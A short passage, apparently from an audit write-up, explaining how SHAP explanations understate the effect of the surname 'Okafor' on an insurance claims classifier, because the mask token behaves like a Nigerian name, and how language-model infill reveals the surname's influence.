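Three explanations give the surname "Okafor" little weight, which is misleading. Replacing it with an English surname lowers the log-odds by an average of 1.18, more than the score of any single word in the SHAP explanation. The classifier probably treats a mask token in place of the surname much like a Nigerian name, so masking "Okafor" barely changes the output. When a language model fills the gap instead, it often inserts an English name, which reveals the surname's effect.

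The auditor can report that the surname influences this decision and that the insurer should not use the SHAP explanation as evidence that it doesn't. The results do not show that anyone deliberately made the explanation misleading. Masking "the" had almost no effect, so the classifier shows no sign of a rule that reacts to every mask token, and an honestly trained classifier could treat masked names the same way. The next step is to repeat the surname test on a few hundred claims, which takes far less computing than generating explanations for them.
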